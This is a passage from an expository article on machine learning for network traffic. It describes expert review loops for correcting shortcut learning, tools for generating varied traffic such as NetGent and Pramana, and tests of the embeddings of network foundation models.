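The decision also depends on the expert. Beltiukov and colleagues acknowledge that experts can be biased and suggest that several of them check each explanation. An expert can also remove a valid signal only because it looks unfamiliar. In the first part of their manifesto, Willinger and colleagues hoped that surrogate trees would teach experts new strategies, but they knew of no case in networking where a tree had done so.

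Beltiukov and colleagues outline the same loop for Heartbleed, without giving scores. They would first add benign downloads with large packets, because web servers send those all the time and packet size alone shouldn't identify an attack. They would then fix the attack program so it closes its connections. For the operating-system classifier that recognised Kali Linux by its location, they would move the machines to different locations.

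### Tools for generating more varied traffic

The evidence for the loop was narrow in 2023. In the second part of the manifesto, Willinger and colleagues report better generalisation but admit that their experience covers only a small sample of tasks and environments. Since then the group has worked mainly on making varied traffic easier to generate. In a November 2025 presentation, *Making the Self-Driving "Net" Work*, Gupta names two gaps in netUnicorn: someone has to write each new application workflow by hand, and the platform has no direct control over network conditions.

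*NetGent* (Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) automates application workflows. A user describes in plain language what to do in each state of an application, such as dismissing a pop-up before playing a video, and an AI agent turns the description into reusable code. According to APNIC's *NetGent agent based automation of network application workflows* (2026), ordinary browser scripts break whenever a site changes its layout, while an agent that consults a language model at every step is too slow, expensive and unstable for large experiments. For network conditions, *NetForge* (Daneshamooz, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, now called NetReplica, that controls the congested link that traffic passes through.

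An expert who suspects that a model has learned the speed of one network can use such tools to record the same application at many speeds. Neither tool is specific to attacks. *ConCap* (2025), from another group, generates labelled traffic for intrusion detection, and its experiments include training detectors from scratch on that traffic.

The group's newest system, *Pramana* (Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues, 2026), combines NetGent with NetReplica. The group collected 255 descriptions of data generated for 66 published papers. Their prototype can produce the data for 27% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for the best earlier tool, and they estimate that ten additions would raise this to 53%. They chose papers on topics such as network measurement and congestion control, so these figures don't show how many security datasets Pramana could repair.

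Collection tools such as Pramana can also create new artefacts. If a user requests a particular congestion-control algorithm (the rules by which a sender adjusts its speed) on a machine outside the system, the prototype runs the experiment without that algorithm and gives no warning. In the team's test, a setting on the sending machine made each queue hold at least twice the intended number of packets. A classifier trained on such data could learn from conditions that the labels don't describe. Pramana leaves data analysis to the researcher, who still has to look for these faults.

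### Models that learn their own features

Gupta also points out that the loop repairs only one model at a time. The group has therefore become more interested in network foundation models, which train on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then need only a small labelled dataset for each task. Such a model converts a flow into an embedding, a long list of numbers with no agreed meanings. A tree that splits on these numbers would be as unreadable as the one for ENIDrift.

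In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined the embeddings without using a decision tree. They tested ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and their own group's model, netFound, on five datasets in three ways.

- **Spread.** They measured how similar the embeddings of different flows are, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.86, so the models describe quite different flows in nearly the same way. Spreading out NetMamba's embeddings raised the F1 of a simple classifier by 0.35 on a dataset of mobile apps, but by only 0.03 on one of attacks on connected devices.
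- **Familiar features.** They compared the embeddings with CICFlowMeter's features, using an index from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.03 for ET-BERT to 0.14 for netFound, and were lower on real internet traffic than on traffic from controlled settings.
- **Sensitivity.** They altered one part of the packets at a time. Changing the payload moved the embeddings of every model except netFound a long way, even though payloads are often encrypted or missing in practice. Changing the time-to-live value hardly moved any of them.

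Guthula and colleagues adopted these tests for netFound because a score on a labelled task depends on both the quality of the embeddings and other factors, such as the design of the classifier on top.

The sensitivity test can't rule out a shortcut, however. In one experiment, changing how a router manages its queue lowered the average similarity of netFound's embeddings only from 0.97 to about 0.95. A simple classifier still distinguished the two conditions with an F1 of 0.93, on datasets of about 100 flows each. A detector built on these embeddings might likewise be able to use a time-to-live value that barely changes them.

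Surrogate trees can still help once the model has been fitted to a task and returns labels. The tree doesn't need the same inputs as the black box, so an analyst can describe each flow with named header fields and flow statistics, then fit the tree to the detector's labels for those flows. If fidelity is high, the tree's top features are candidates for the usual tests on the whole detector. If fidelity is low, the detector may be using information that these fields and statistics leave out, and the payload is a good place to look first.
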